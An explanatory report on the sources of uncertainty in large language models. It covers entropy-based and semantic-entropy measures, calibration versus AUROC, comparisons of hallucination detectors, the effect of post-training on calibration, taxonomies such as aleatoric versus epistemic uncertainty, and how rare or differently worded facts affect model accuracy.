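# Why language models are uncertain: missing knowledge, ambiguous questions and competing predictions

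## How a language model's certainty is measured

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions are probabilities, which may fall almost entirely on one answer or be spread over several. A model's certainty is how strongly its probabilities, or its repeated answers, favour one answer. A model can be certain of an answer that is false. Researchers commonly trace low certainty to one of three causes: the model lacks the fact, the question is unclear, or several continuations compete as the model writes.

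Much of the interest in the subject comes from hallucination, which has no settled definition. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use the word for confident, plausible falsehoods. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the same line of research, defines it as "plausible but false statements", without mentioning confidence. Both use it for false statements that a model presents as fact. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

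Researchers rarely check whether a model states its wrong answers as if they were fact. In most experiments, they ask the model factual questions, compare its answers with a reference, and count any wrong answer as a hallucination.

### From probabilities to text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. A decoding procedure then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position.

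Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so it can produce a wrong answer even when the right one is more probable. Beam search keeps several of the most likely partial texts and extends them all.

Sampling has a setting called temperature, written T, that sharpens or flattens the distribution. Every score is divided by T before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they become 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105 at T = 0.5, and 0.415, 0.322 and 0.263 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. The variety in a model's repeated answers therefore depends partly on the settings. Greedy decoding returns the same answer each time, so repeated answers don't show how probability is spread across the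 alternatives.

### The main measures

The most direct measure is the probability of the answer itself. For a question x and an answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂, … yₙ, it is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, each of which is at most one, so long answers get low probabilities merely for being long. The usual fix is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. Perplexity, a common score, is a transformation of that average. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this fix in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but acknowledge that it has "little theoretical justification".

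A worse problem is that a model's probability can be split between different wordings of the same answer. Suppose that a model, asked "What is the capital of France?", assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.3 to "It is Paris" and 0.2 to "Lyon". The most likely string has a probability of only 0.5, although the two answers that mean Paris have a total probability of 0.8.

Entropy describes the whole distribution instead of one answer. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads:

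H(x) = −Σ P(y | x) log₂ P(y | x)

For the three strings, this gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 1.49 bits. Three equally likely answers would give 1.58 bits, so by this measure the model appears close to guessing at random, but most of that apparent uncertainty is about wording. Measures that work token by token have the same problem. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) reports false alarms caused by uncertainty over style and sentence construction, especially near the start of an answer.

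Semantic entropy removes the wording first. It adds up the probabilities of all answers that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the resulting meanings c:

P(c | x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over the answers y with meaning c

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log₂ P(c | x)

"Paris" and "It is Paris" merge into one meaning with probability 0.8, Lyon keeps 0.2, and the entropy falls from 1.49 bits to 0.72.

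Nobody can list every answer a model might give, so Farquhar and colleagues estimate the quantity from samples. They draw ten answers and use a second language model to check which ones mean the same thing, grouping two answers only if each entails the other, given the question. A cruder version, for models whose probabilities are unavailable, estimates each group's probability from its share of the samples and performs about as well.

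These estimates are noisy when there are few samples. In the Paris example, all five sampled answers will be Paris about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), which makes the estimated entropy zero. The procedure can also group answers incorrectly. When a model gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the procedure treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

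Agreement between samples is a simpler relative. One fixes an answer a, draws M further answers, and averages their similarity s to it, on a scale from 0 to 1:

agreement(a) = (1/M) Σ s(yᵢ, a)

If s is 1 when two answers have the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the expected agreement is 0.8 for Paris and 0.2 for Lyon. Semantic entropy is 0.72 bits whichever answer the model prints, because it measures uncertainty over the whole question. This difference matters when deciding whether to trust a particular answer, since only expected agreement is specific to that answer. Some newer measures multiply two kinds of signal, as CoCoA does with an answer's improbability and its disagreement with the samples.

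Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* that random sampling is wasteful for short answers, because 30 to 50 per cent of the draws repeat an earlier one. They instead use the distinct answers that beam search finds and weight each by its probability. In their illustration, five random draws for the singer of "Thriller" give an agreement of two in five with "Michael Jackson", while the weighted beam gives 0.58. Better estimation does not help when the model puts most of its probability on a wrong answer. In their example about the capital of the Australian state of Victoria, which is Melbourne, all five draws answer "Canberra" and the beam gives it 0.90.

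The last main measure is confidence stated in words, which requires neither access to probabilities nor repeated sampling. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested several ways of eliciting it. A prompt can request an answer and a probability together, or the answer first and the probability in a second turn. It can also request several candidate answers with a probability for each, which usually worked better, or a phrase such as "almost certain", which the researchers converted into a number using a survey of 123 people. The stated confidence is itself generated text, so it may not match the distribution from which the answer came. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a model gives a wrong figure for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica and, when asked,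 replies that it is "100% confident".

### Two ways to judge a measure

A certainty score can be good in two different senses. It can match how often the model's answers are correct, or it can rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster. On days when the forecast is a 70 per cent chance of rain, it should rain about 70 per cent of the time. Likewise, about 70 per cent of the answers a model gives with 70 per cent confidence should be right. The standard summary is expected calibration error, which is zero when calibration is perfect. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers.

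The other standard figure, AUROC, is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A score can be well calibrated and have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If a model gets 70 per cent of a test right, giving every answer a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Scores of 0.99 for every right answer and 0.98 for every wrong one have an AUROC of 1 but are very poorly calibrated. AUROC can also be calculated for entropy, which is not naturally interpreted as a chance of being right, and it is the measure usually reported in work on detecting hallucinations.

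### Semantic entropy as a detector

Farquhar and colleagues published the best-known test of such a detector in *Nature* in June 2024. They aimed to catch only the hallucinations they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes them. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might correctly answer KRAS G12C on one run and then answer KRAS G12D on the next.

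In the test, six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) answered five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic. The researchers withheld the reference passages that accompany some of these questions, because with them the models made too few mistakes to study. For each question, the researchers graded one low-temperature answer and computed semantic entropy from ten samples at temperature 1. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for plain entropy, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier that used the network's internal activations.

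Semantic entropy's advantage over plain entropy is good evidence that differences in wording had been hiding a usable signal. The researchers acknowledge that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception from its training data. If every sample repeats the same error, semantic entropy is zero. According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), nearly half of unanimous answers are wrong in some datasets.

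Detectors in general have done worse in later tests. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that many studies had graded answers unreliably, using ROUGE, a score that counts overlapping words. On 200 answers, many of them chosen because ROUGE and a language-model judge disagreed, ROUGE's agreement with human graders was 0.14 and the judge's was 0.72. Regrading with the judge cut the AUROC of one perplexity-based detector from 0.852 to 0.584 on one question set. Semantic entropy held up better than the other detectors, with an average AUROC of 0.760 on a Llama model and 0.712 on a Mistral model. But simple statistics of answer length did about as well as the sophisticated detectors.

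*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, testing 16 detectors on 17 datasets under one protocol. Five representative detectors had the following average AUROCs on question answering.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated in words | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.644 |
| Agreement between samples (SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore version) | 0.729 | 0.712 | 0.621 | 0.603 |
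| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Perplexity of a single answer | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Classifier on internal activations (SAPLMA) | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

Semantic entropy scores 0.59 to 0.66, well below its 2024 figure. Li and colleagues changed several things, including the models, the number of samples (five instead of ten) and the kinds of question, which now include multiple choice and reading comprehension. It is therefore hard to say which change lowered the scores. The perplexity row is perhaps more surprising, since perplexity needs only one answer and still beats semantic entropy on all four models.

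Classifiers that use internal activations score highest, and the best of them, PRISM, reaches 0.82. Even PRISM puts a right and a wrong answer in the wrong order almost one time in five. Classifiers like SAPLMA also learn from labelled right and wrong answers, and each dataset in the benchmark supplied its own training examples. Farquhar and colleagues had found that such a classifier loses accuracy when the questions differ from those it was trained on.

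### What post-training does to calibration

Developers build a language model in two stages. Pretraining fits the model to a huge body of text and produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through fine-tuning on example answers (instruction tuning) and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly.

Base models are generally well calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this for meanings, not just tokens. They drew 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, and the small ones did no worse than the large ones.

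Their explanation rests on the training objective. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually followed. Suppose each question in a set has two candidate answers, and the one the model rates more likely is right 60 per cent of the time but gets a probability of 0.7. The average penalty is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the average penalty to 0.673, the lowest possible value. A model trained to convergence should have made easy corrections like this one, provided the network can estimate, before it starts to write, how likely it is to end up at each answer. If training instead rewards right answers, the expected reward for giving that answer with probability p is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which keeps rising until p = 1, so the objective favours putting all the probability on the most likely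 answer.

The evidence fits this fairly well. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Nakkiran and colleagues found post-trained models mostly overconfident. When they compared three versions of one Mistral model, the version with preference tuning was badly calibrated, while the base model and the version with only instruction tuning did better. The instruction-tuning result seems to conflict with earlier work, summarised in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), which found that instruction tuning and synthetic training data were the main causes of poor calibration. Post-training can also make confidence depend on things irrelevant to the answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that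 instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when a prompt presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found the chat version of Llama 2 more sensitive than the base version to how a question was phrased.

Poorly calibrated models can be underconfident as well as overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found underconfidence in base models that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems. On grade-school problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, even though it had only a weak plurality. Losing calibration is not always a defect. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts with no learnable pattern, a model calibrated to its training text must make errors. A model that says "I don't know" instead of guessing therefore has to give up calibration in their sense.

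Asking a model to state its confidence can recover part of the calibration lost in post-training. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's calibration error on trivia questions fell from 0.140, when they estimated probabilities from samples, to 0.068, when the model stated its confidence. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the error fell only from 0.451 to 0.389. The gains were less consistent for Llama 2 70B, the one open model in the study. Stated confidence may do so poorly in the table above partly because the table covers only open models and measures how well confidence ranks answers, not how closely it matches actual accuracy.

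A 2026 *Nature* paper by Kalai and colleagues found that more recent commercial models were still overconfident. The researchers told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 that a right answer to a factual question would earn full credit, a refusal 75 per cent of it and a wrong answer nothing. Under those rules, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. All four models would have scored higher by refusing every question.

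### One number, several causes

Even if one of these measures worked perfectly, different kinds of uncertainty could produce the same entropy, such as the 0.72 bits in the Paris example. If the prompt is "What is the capital of France?", the 0.2 probability on Lyon suggests a weakly stored fact, and looking it up would help. If the prompt is "Name a large French city", both answers are right and nothing needs fixing. If the prompt is "What is the capital there?", "there" might mean France or the region of Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes, whose capital is Lyon, and the sensible response is to ask which one the user means.

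*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models. Every measure got worse at separating good responses from bad ones when the test included questions that had several right answers or lacked essential context. Uncertainty scores rose when there were several right answers but, surprisingly, fell when context was missing.

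## The list of causes and where it came from

This report's three causes of uncertainty appear together in one sentence in the background section of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* by Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), a paper about false answers that models give with high certainty. Simhi and colleagues attribute low certainty to gaps in knowledge, to ambiguity in the training data or the user's query, and to "competing internal predictions during decoding". They cite four works for the whole list, without saying which work supports which cause. All four discuss missing knowledge and either ambiguity or something close to it, but none lists competing internal predictions as a cause.

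### What the four works contain

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Processing*, follow a query through a language system and find uncertainty at three stages: input, system and output. At the input stage, words are ambiguous ("apple" can be a fruit or a company), users make spelling mistakes, and one text can have several correct outputs, as when a sentence has more than one good translation. A query can also be unlike anything in the training data, and the survey discusses lack of knowledge mainly in connection with such queries. The system stage covers the developers' choices, such as the network's size, the learning rate and who labels the data, and different choices would have produced a somewhat different model.

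The sources of uncertainty at the output stage depend on the task. For generated text, a major difficulty is that the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ strings of five tokens. No search procedure can examine them all, so the string a search returns may not be the most probable one. The survey's closest point to competing predictions is that a model must select one output when several are correct. The survey presents this as a fact about language, not about the inside of the model.

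Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, start from how people produce language. They extend the "triangle of reference", a 1923 diagram of how words relate to meanings, into a "double triangle" with three steps. A speaker infers a meaning from the input, forms a meaning to express in reply, and puts that meaning into words. Each step can go several ways:

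- The input may have several meanings. The Greek sentence "Τρώει" can mean that he, she or it is eating.
- One understood meaning may invite different replies. People who understand "Should we have guns at home?" in the same way still answer it differently.
- One intended reply may have many wordings.

These steps correspond to ambiguity, several acceptable answers, and the variation in wording that semantic entropy removes. Baan and colleagues add three sources related to the model: how developers specify it, how training estimates its parameters, and how far new inputs differ from the training data. They mention the decoding algorithm only as one of many design choices, along with the network's width and depth.

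*Rethinking the Uncertainty* (Beigi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is specifically about large language models. It mainly divides uncertainty into operational uncertainty, which arises as developers build and run a model, and output uncertainty, which a reader faces when trying to use the model's text. Operational uncertainty includes ambiguous words, errors and gaps in the training text, the choice of architecture, disagreement among the people who label data for post-training, and queries unlike the training data. It also includes the "sampling and decoding strategy", meaning settings such as temperature and beam search. In the paper's example of output uncertainty, a model gives a doctor several possible diagnoses that are unsupported or contradictory, and the doctor must decide which to investigate.

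Neither sampling settings nor contradictory diagnoses describe competing predictions. Sampling settings affect which token the procedure picks, but they don't explain why two tokens were both likely. Contradictory diagnoses appear in finished text, and the model may have written each one with high certainty.

A better match comes near the end of the survey, where Beigi and colleagues complain that confidence scores do not show whether uncertainty comes from ambiguous input, insufficient knowledge or conflicting information in the training data. This is almost the list in Simhi and colleagues, with conflicting data in place of competing predictions, and it may be where the list came from. The two differ, though, because conflicting data is a cause of competing predictions. If half the web pages about a battle give one date and half give another, a well-calibrated model will split its probability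 between the dates.

The fourth work, *MAQA* by Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024), introduces a dataset of questions with several right answers. It divides uncertainty into model uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge, and data uncertainty, which is randomness in what users ask, mainly questions with more than one answer. Yang and colleagues distinguish such questions from ambiguous ones. "What are the renewable energy sources?" is clear, and no clarification would leave just one answer. They removed ambiguous questions from their dataset, so their paper is weak support for ambiguity as a cause. It is much better support for a cause that the sentence in Simhi and colleagues omits, which is that several answers can be right.

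### A precedent from 2018

*Confidence Modeling for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Dong, Quirk and Lapata, 2018) had already identified three causes of uncertainty in an older kind of neural network, the semantic parser, which translates a sentence into a formal command such as a database query. Model uncertainty arises because training could have produced different parameters, data uncertainty because the training examples may not cover the input, and input uncertainty because the sentence may be ambiguous.

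They designed separate measures for model, data and input uncertainty. For model uncertainty, they ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and recorded how much the probability of the output varied. For data uncertainty, they counted unknown words and used a language model to estimate how typical the sentence was of the training data. For input uncertainty, they computed the entropy of the output and the variance of the top candidates' probabilities.

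The variance measure is an early way of detecting rival answers. The variance is very low when the parser gives its two leading candidates similar probabilities. For example, "The flight is at 9 o'clock" can mean 9 am or 9 pm, and Dong and colleagues note that choosing is hard when both readings are highly likely. If the parser gave the two readings probabilities of 0.48 and 0.47, their variance would be 0.000025, compared with 0.216 for probabilities of 0.94 and 0.01.

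However, the measure doesn't show why competing predictions have similar probabilities. A parser that had seen too few examples of clock times might also divide its probability evenly, even if the sentence included "9 in the morning". Dong and colleagues did not have to separate these causes, because they fed all their measures into another model that predicted the parse's accuracy. Its predictions were better than the parser's own output probability on both of their datasets, which supports the measures as a group but does not show that each one isolates its intended cause.

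The term "data uncertainty" has also changed meaning, which is confusing. In the 2018 paper, it means that the training data lack something, which is a form of missing knowledge. Yang and colleagues use it to mean that a question has several right answers, and they contrast this with missing knowledge.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Yang and colleagues take their two categories from an older division used in most of this literature. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome being predicted, and epistemic uncertainty is the predictor's lack of knowledge. According to the standard account, more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. For example, tossing a coin many times can show whether it is fair, but if it is, those tosses will not help to predict the next one.

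The usual formula in machine learning considers many versions of a model, each with parameters θ that fit the training data reasonably well:

H(y) = E[H(y | θ)] + I(y; θ)

H(y) is the entropy of the versions' averaged prediction. E[H(y | θ)] is the average entropy of the individual versions' predictions, which counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information, I(y; θ), measures how much the versions disagree, which counts as epistemic uncertainty.

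If two equally plausible versions of a model both give "yes" a probability of 0.5 on a yes-or-no question, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it is aleatoric. If one version gives "yes" a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

A deployed language model normally has a single set of weights. With one version there is no disagreement, so I(y; θ) is zero and all the entropy counts as aleatoric. In the Paris example, all 0.72 bits would count as randomness in the world, although France has only one capital. Researchers can train several versions and compare them, but this is expensive for large models.

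Three of the four works that Simhi and colleagues cite express doubts about the division. Hu and colleagues use it but find no clear boundary, and Beigi and colleagues consider it too coarse for language models. Baan and colleagues make the most specific objection, that it conflates whether an uncertainty comes from the data or the model with whether anyone can reduce it. Differences between people's written answers come from the data, so they are irreducible under the standard account, but clearer instructions to the writers would reduce them. Uncertainty about parameters comes from the model and is supposedly reducible, but a developer who never represents alternative parameters cannot reduce it.

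Baan and colleagues therefore propose a taxonomy that places sources of uncertainty along two dimensions. The horizontal dimension runs from data to model, and the vertical one from less to more reducible. Decisions about data collection, design and training can make a source more or less reducible without changing where it comes from.

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes a similar point, also using a coin toss. The toss looks random, but someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict it better than chance, so whether the uncertainty is aleatoric depends on what the analysis includes. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise separates the source of an uncertainty from whether it can be reduced. It adds that "aleatoric" covers both noise that a richer model could explain and randomness inherent in the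 underlying theory.

### Conflicting definitions, and a defence

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that the definitions contradict one another even in toy examples. One is the case above, where only two versions remain, one sure of "yes" and the other sure of "no". Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible versions, but close to its minimum if it depends on how many versions remain plausible. A third school measures how close the question is to the training data, and the example does not give enough information to determine that.

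Aleatoric uncertainty also has conflicting definitions. Suppose someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. Some error remains however much data they collect, so one school calls it aleatoric. Another school disagrees because a curved model would remove that error. Many methods define epistemic uncertainty as what is left after subtracting the aleatoric part, so the choice of definition changes both numbers.

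The two estimates can also be hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests by Mucsányi and others in which the rank correlation between the estimates was 0.8 to 0.999 across many methods. Their example comes from image classification. They acknowledge that imperfect estimators could produce such correlations even if the two quantities were distinct, but reply that the quantities interact even in the exact formula for a simple linear model.

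Conversation makes the boundary even less clear. No amount of training would settle the earlier question "What is the capital there?", so the uncertainty seems aleatoric. But a chatbot can ask the user which place they mean, which makes the uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues draw on the engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen, who concluded in 2009 that the labels only indicate which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

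*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) addresses part of this dispute with a proof that no classification can define epistemic uncertainty both as the mutual information in the formula and as the part that disappears with more training data. The proof constructs a case with no noise, where a hidden yes-or-no fact determines the answer but never appears in the ordinary data. Versions of the model differ on this fact, so the formula gives one bit of epistemic uncertainty. More data of the same kind never reduces it, but a single observation of a different kind would remove it. A language model could be in this position when a fact appears only in a private document, and the user could remove the uncertainty by pasting that document into the prompt.

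*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that asking whether uncertainty is reducible is incomplete without naming the resource that would reduce it. More computing time can help training fit the data better, more data can improve the estimates, and a larger class of models can represent patterns that a smaller class cannot. Extra data can even increase uncertainty, because an overconfident model may become less certain as it becomes more accurate about the true probabilities.

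Kirchhof and colleagues themselves set out a mainly practical case for keeping the terms, and largely accept it. The words are familiar (about one preprint a day used them in its title or abstract in 2024), they convey roughly what a method is for, and they remain useful during training, especially for deciding which examples to label next. The formula can also still be justified in a limited sense. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* derives its two terms from a general principle, but calls them "average entropy" and "predictive disagreement", which describe what the terms measure without implying that either can be reduced.

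That defence is reasonable when a researcher defines the terms for a particular purpose, as Kirchhof and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't make them a good guide to why a chatbot is uncertain. Missing knowledge is usually epistemic and a question with several right answers is usually aleatoric. An ambiguous question can be either, and competing predictions don't clearly fit either term.

### Newer lists

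*A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses* (Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) gives ambiguity its own category, "prompt ambiguity", alongside the classical pair of model uncertainty and aleatoric uncertainty, which it calls outcome variability. In the paper's examples, a request for a car's fuel economy is ambiguous if it doesn't specify city or motorway driving. Model uncertainty arises when someone asks a model trained in 2023 about a 2024 car. Outcome variability affects questions such as how long it takes to drive across Manhattan, where even a well-informed answer should be a range, perhaps 20 to 45 minutes.

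They also tried to identify the causes from GPT-3.5's probabilities. The five most likely tokens gave some useful information. Asking for the cargo space of a real car, without saying whether the rear seats were folded, often produced two peaks. The cargo space of a fictional car tended to produce a low, flat distribution, the time a delivery would take a rough bell shape, and the length of a well-documented car one sharp peak. Asking the model to list 25 guesses worked poorly.

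The test was small, and the researchers describe the shapes without reporting how often one could identify the right cause from them. Still, the test suggests that a distribution's shape can contain information that a single entropy figure leaves out. The two peaks are also competing predictions, and here an ambiguous question produced them.

Lists published in 2026 still differ in their categories. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) names input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and decoding randomness, and recommends a remedy for each: ask the user, look the fact up, or change the sampling settings. *Why Don't You Know?* has no category for decoding. It tests only missing knowledge, ambiguity and variability in the acceptable outputs, on the grounds that many proposed sources are hard to isolate, depend on the model or correlate closely with one another. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation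 Models* (2026), a broad survey, includes ambiguous questions, open-ended questions, and training data that are sparse, conflicting or outdated.

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, derive four sources from the steps of the computation. The input x and the weights θ determine the next-token distributions T, and a decoding procedure f turns these into the output y:

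T = P(x, θ)

y = f(T)

Input uncertainty arises from ambiguous, incomplete or slightly altered prompts. Parameter uncertainty arises because other plausible weights would have given different next-token distributions. Token-level uncertainty is the spread of those distributions, and decoding uncertainty is the variation that the decoding procedure adds. Ou and colleagues treat uncertainty in step-by-step reasoning as the result of these four sources accumulating from one step to the next, not as a fifth source.

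| List | Missing knowledge | Ambiguous question | Several acceptable answers | Closest entry to competing predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* | Knowledge gaps | Input ambiguity | No separate entry | Decoding randomness |
| *Why Don't You Know?* | Model knowledge | Input ambiguity | Output variability | None |
| *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* | Sparse or outdated training data | Input with several meanings | Open-ended questions | Conflicting training data |
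| Ou and colleagues | Parameter uncertainty, in part | Input uncertainty | No separate entry | Token-level uncertainty |

Missing knowledge and ambiguity appear in every row, though under different names, but the entries in the last column refer to more than one cause.

### Two meanings of "decoding"

*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* attributes decoding randomness to the sampling process itself. Ou and colleagues also use "decoding uncertainty" to refer to the sampling procedure, as do Beigi and colleagues in their entry on sampling settings. Simhi and colleagues use "decoding" differently, in a phrase that describes competing predictions that exist while the model is generating text, however the next token is chosen.

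Two predictions can compete closely even when the decoding procedure adds no randomness. Suppose a model gives "1912" a probability of 0.51 and "1913" a probability of 0.49. Greedy decoding returns "1912" every time, even though the two answers are almost equally probable.

Token-level uncertainty in Ou and colleagues is closer to what Simhi and colleagues describe, but it is questionable as a separate cause. The input and weights fix the distribution for the first token, and the spread of that distribution is the uncertainty that needs explaining. Ou and colleagues accept that inputs and parameters shape token-level uncertainty, but maintain that it also has some randomness of its own. The same criticism applies to "competing predictions" if the phrase means only that two tokens have similar probabilities, since that just restates that certainty is low.

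From here on, "decoding" means only the procedure for choosing tokens, not the competition between predictions. Competing predictions are two or more continuations, or signals inside the network that favour them, that each have substantial weight when the model chooses a token. A knowledge gap is a fact that the model's weights do not store, or store too weakly to produce the answer reliably. An ambiguous input has two or more reasonable readings with different answers, while a multi-answer question is clear but has several correct answers.

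Under these definitions, a knowledge gap or an ambiguous input can produce competing predictions. To show that competition is a separate cause, an experiment would have to detect it when the question is clear and has only one right answer, and the model has learned the fact.

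## Missing knowledge

A model may fail to give a fact for four different reasons, and each of them is a kind of knowledge gap:

- The fact never appeared in the training data, perhaps because it is in a private document or concerns a later event.
- The fact appeared too rarely for the model to learn it well.
- The model learned a fact that has since changed.
- The model stores the fact but does not produce it in answer to the question.

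Looking the fact up helps in all four cases, but the way to improve the model itself depends on the case. More training text should help a model learn a rare fact, but may do little for a fact that the model already stores but can't recall. The cases also differ in how they affect certainty. A model has little basis for favouring one date if its training text never mentioned someone's birthday, but it may still name a former prime minister as the current one with near certainty if it learned the name from thousands of articles.

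*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, has a separate category for facts that nobody knows, since no model could have learned them.

### When the wording decides the answer

The definition of a knowledge gap is hardest to apply when a model gives a fact under one wording but not another. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a formal rule that tests, for each wording, whether the right answer's probability exceeds a chosen threshold above 0.5. A fact that passes under every wording is "prompt-agnostic" knowledge, and one that fails under every wording is outside the model's knowledge. A fact that passes under only some wordings is "prompt-sensitive" and still counts as knowledge, because one successful wording is enough.

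*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) shows how common the in-between cases are. The researchers asked 13 models about each of 14,672 facts, changing only the name of the person or thing in question. Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. It also answered that José García Castro played baseball, but gave the right sport, soccer, when the question called him Pepillo II. In a preliminary test of the same model, changing the name turned a right answer wrong, or a wrong one right, in 23.7 per cent of pairs. Across the 13 models, aliases and abbreviations caused more of these changes than differences in spelling did.

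A knowledge gap, as defined earlier, includes facts that a model stores too weakly to give reliably. Guetta's occupation is therefore a gap for Pythia-12B, as a fact that the model stores but doesn't recall. Another possible explanation is that the model never learned that Jack Back is Guetta, which it would need to know to answer the question about him. The soccer answer is doubtful evidence that the model stores the fact, because "Pepillo II" may resemble other footballers' names, which would make the answer easy to guess. Unless an answer is hard to guess, getting it right once doesn't show that a model stores the fact.

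### Rare facts

Most named things appear in text only a few times. In the training corpus of *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing what models learn from their training data, about 3.2 million entities have one to ten hyperlinks pointing to them, and only 13,000 have more than 1,000. Researchers call these rarely mentioned entities the long tail.

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of this problem to two papers from 2023. Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy correlated strongly with the number of training documents containing the relevant entity. Mallen and colleagues found that models' memory was reliable only for popular entities. Neither result rules out the possibility that questions about obscure things are simply harder.

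Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ComparisonQA*, tried to remove that difference by asking the same question about two entities of the same type, such as two universities. One entity has many connections in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and the other has few. The benchmark has 283,000 such pairs, all multiple choice with four options. Accuracy fell and uncertainty rose for rare entities in every model tested, including these four, which answered without worked examples:

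| Model | Accuracy, common | Accuracy, rare | Uncertainty, common | Uncertainty, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 80.7% | 69.0% | 77.6 | 117.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 73.5% | 63.1% | 44.7 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.6% | 73.9% | 13.5 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.9% | 85.8% | 14.2 | 31.0 |

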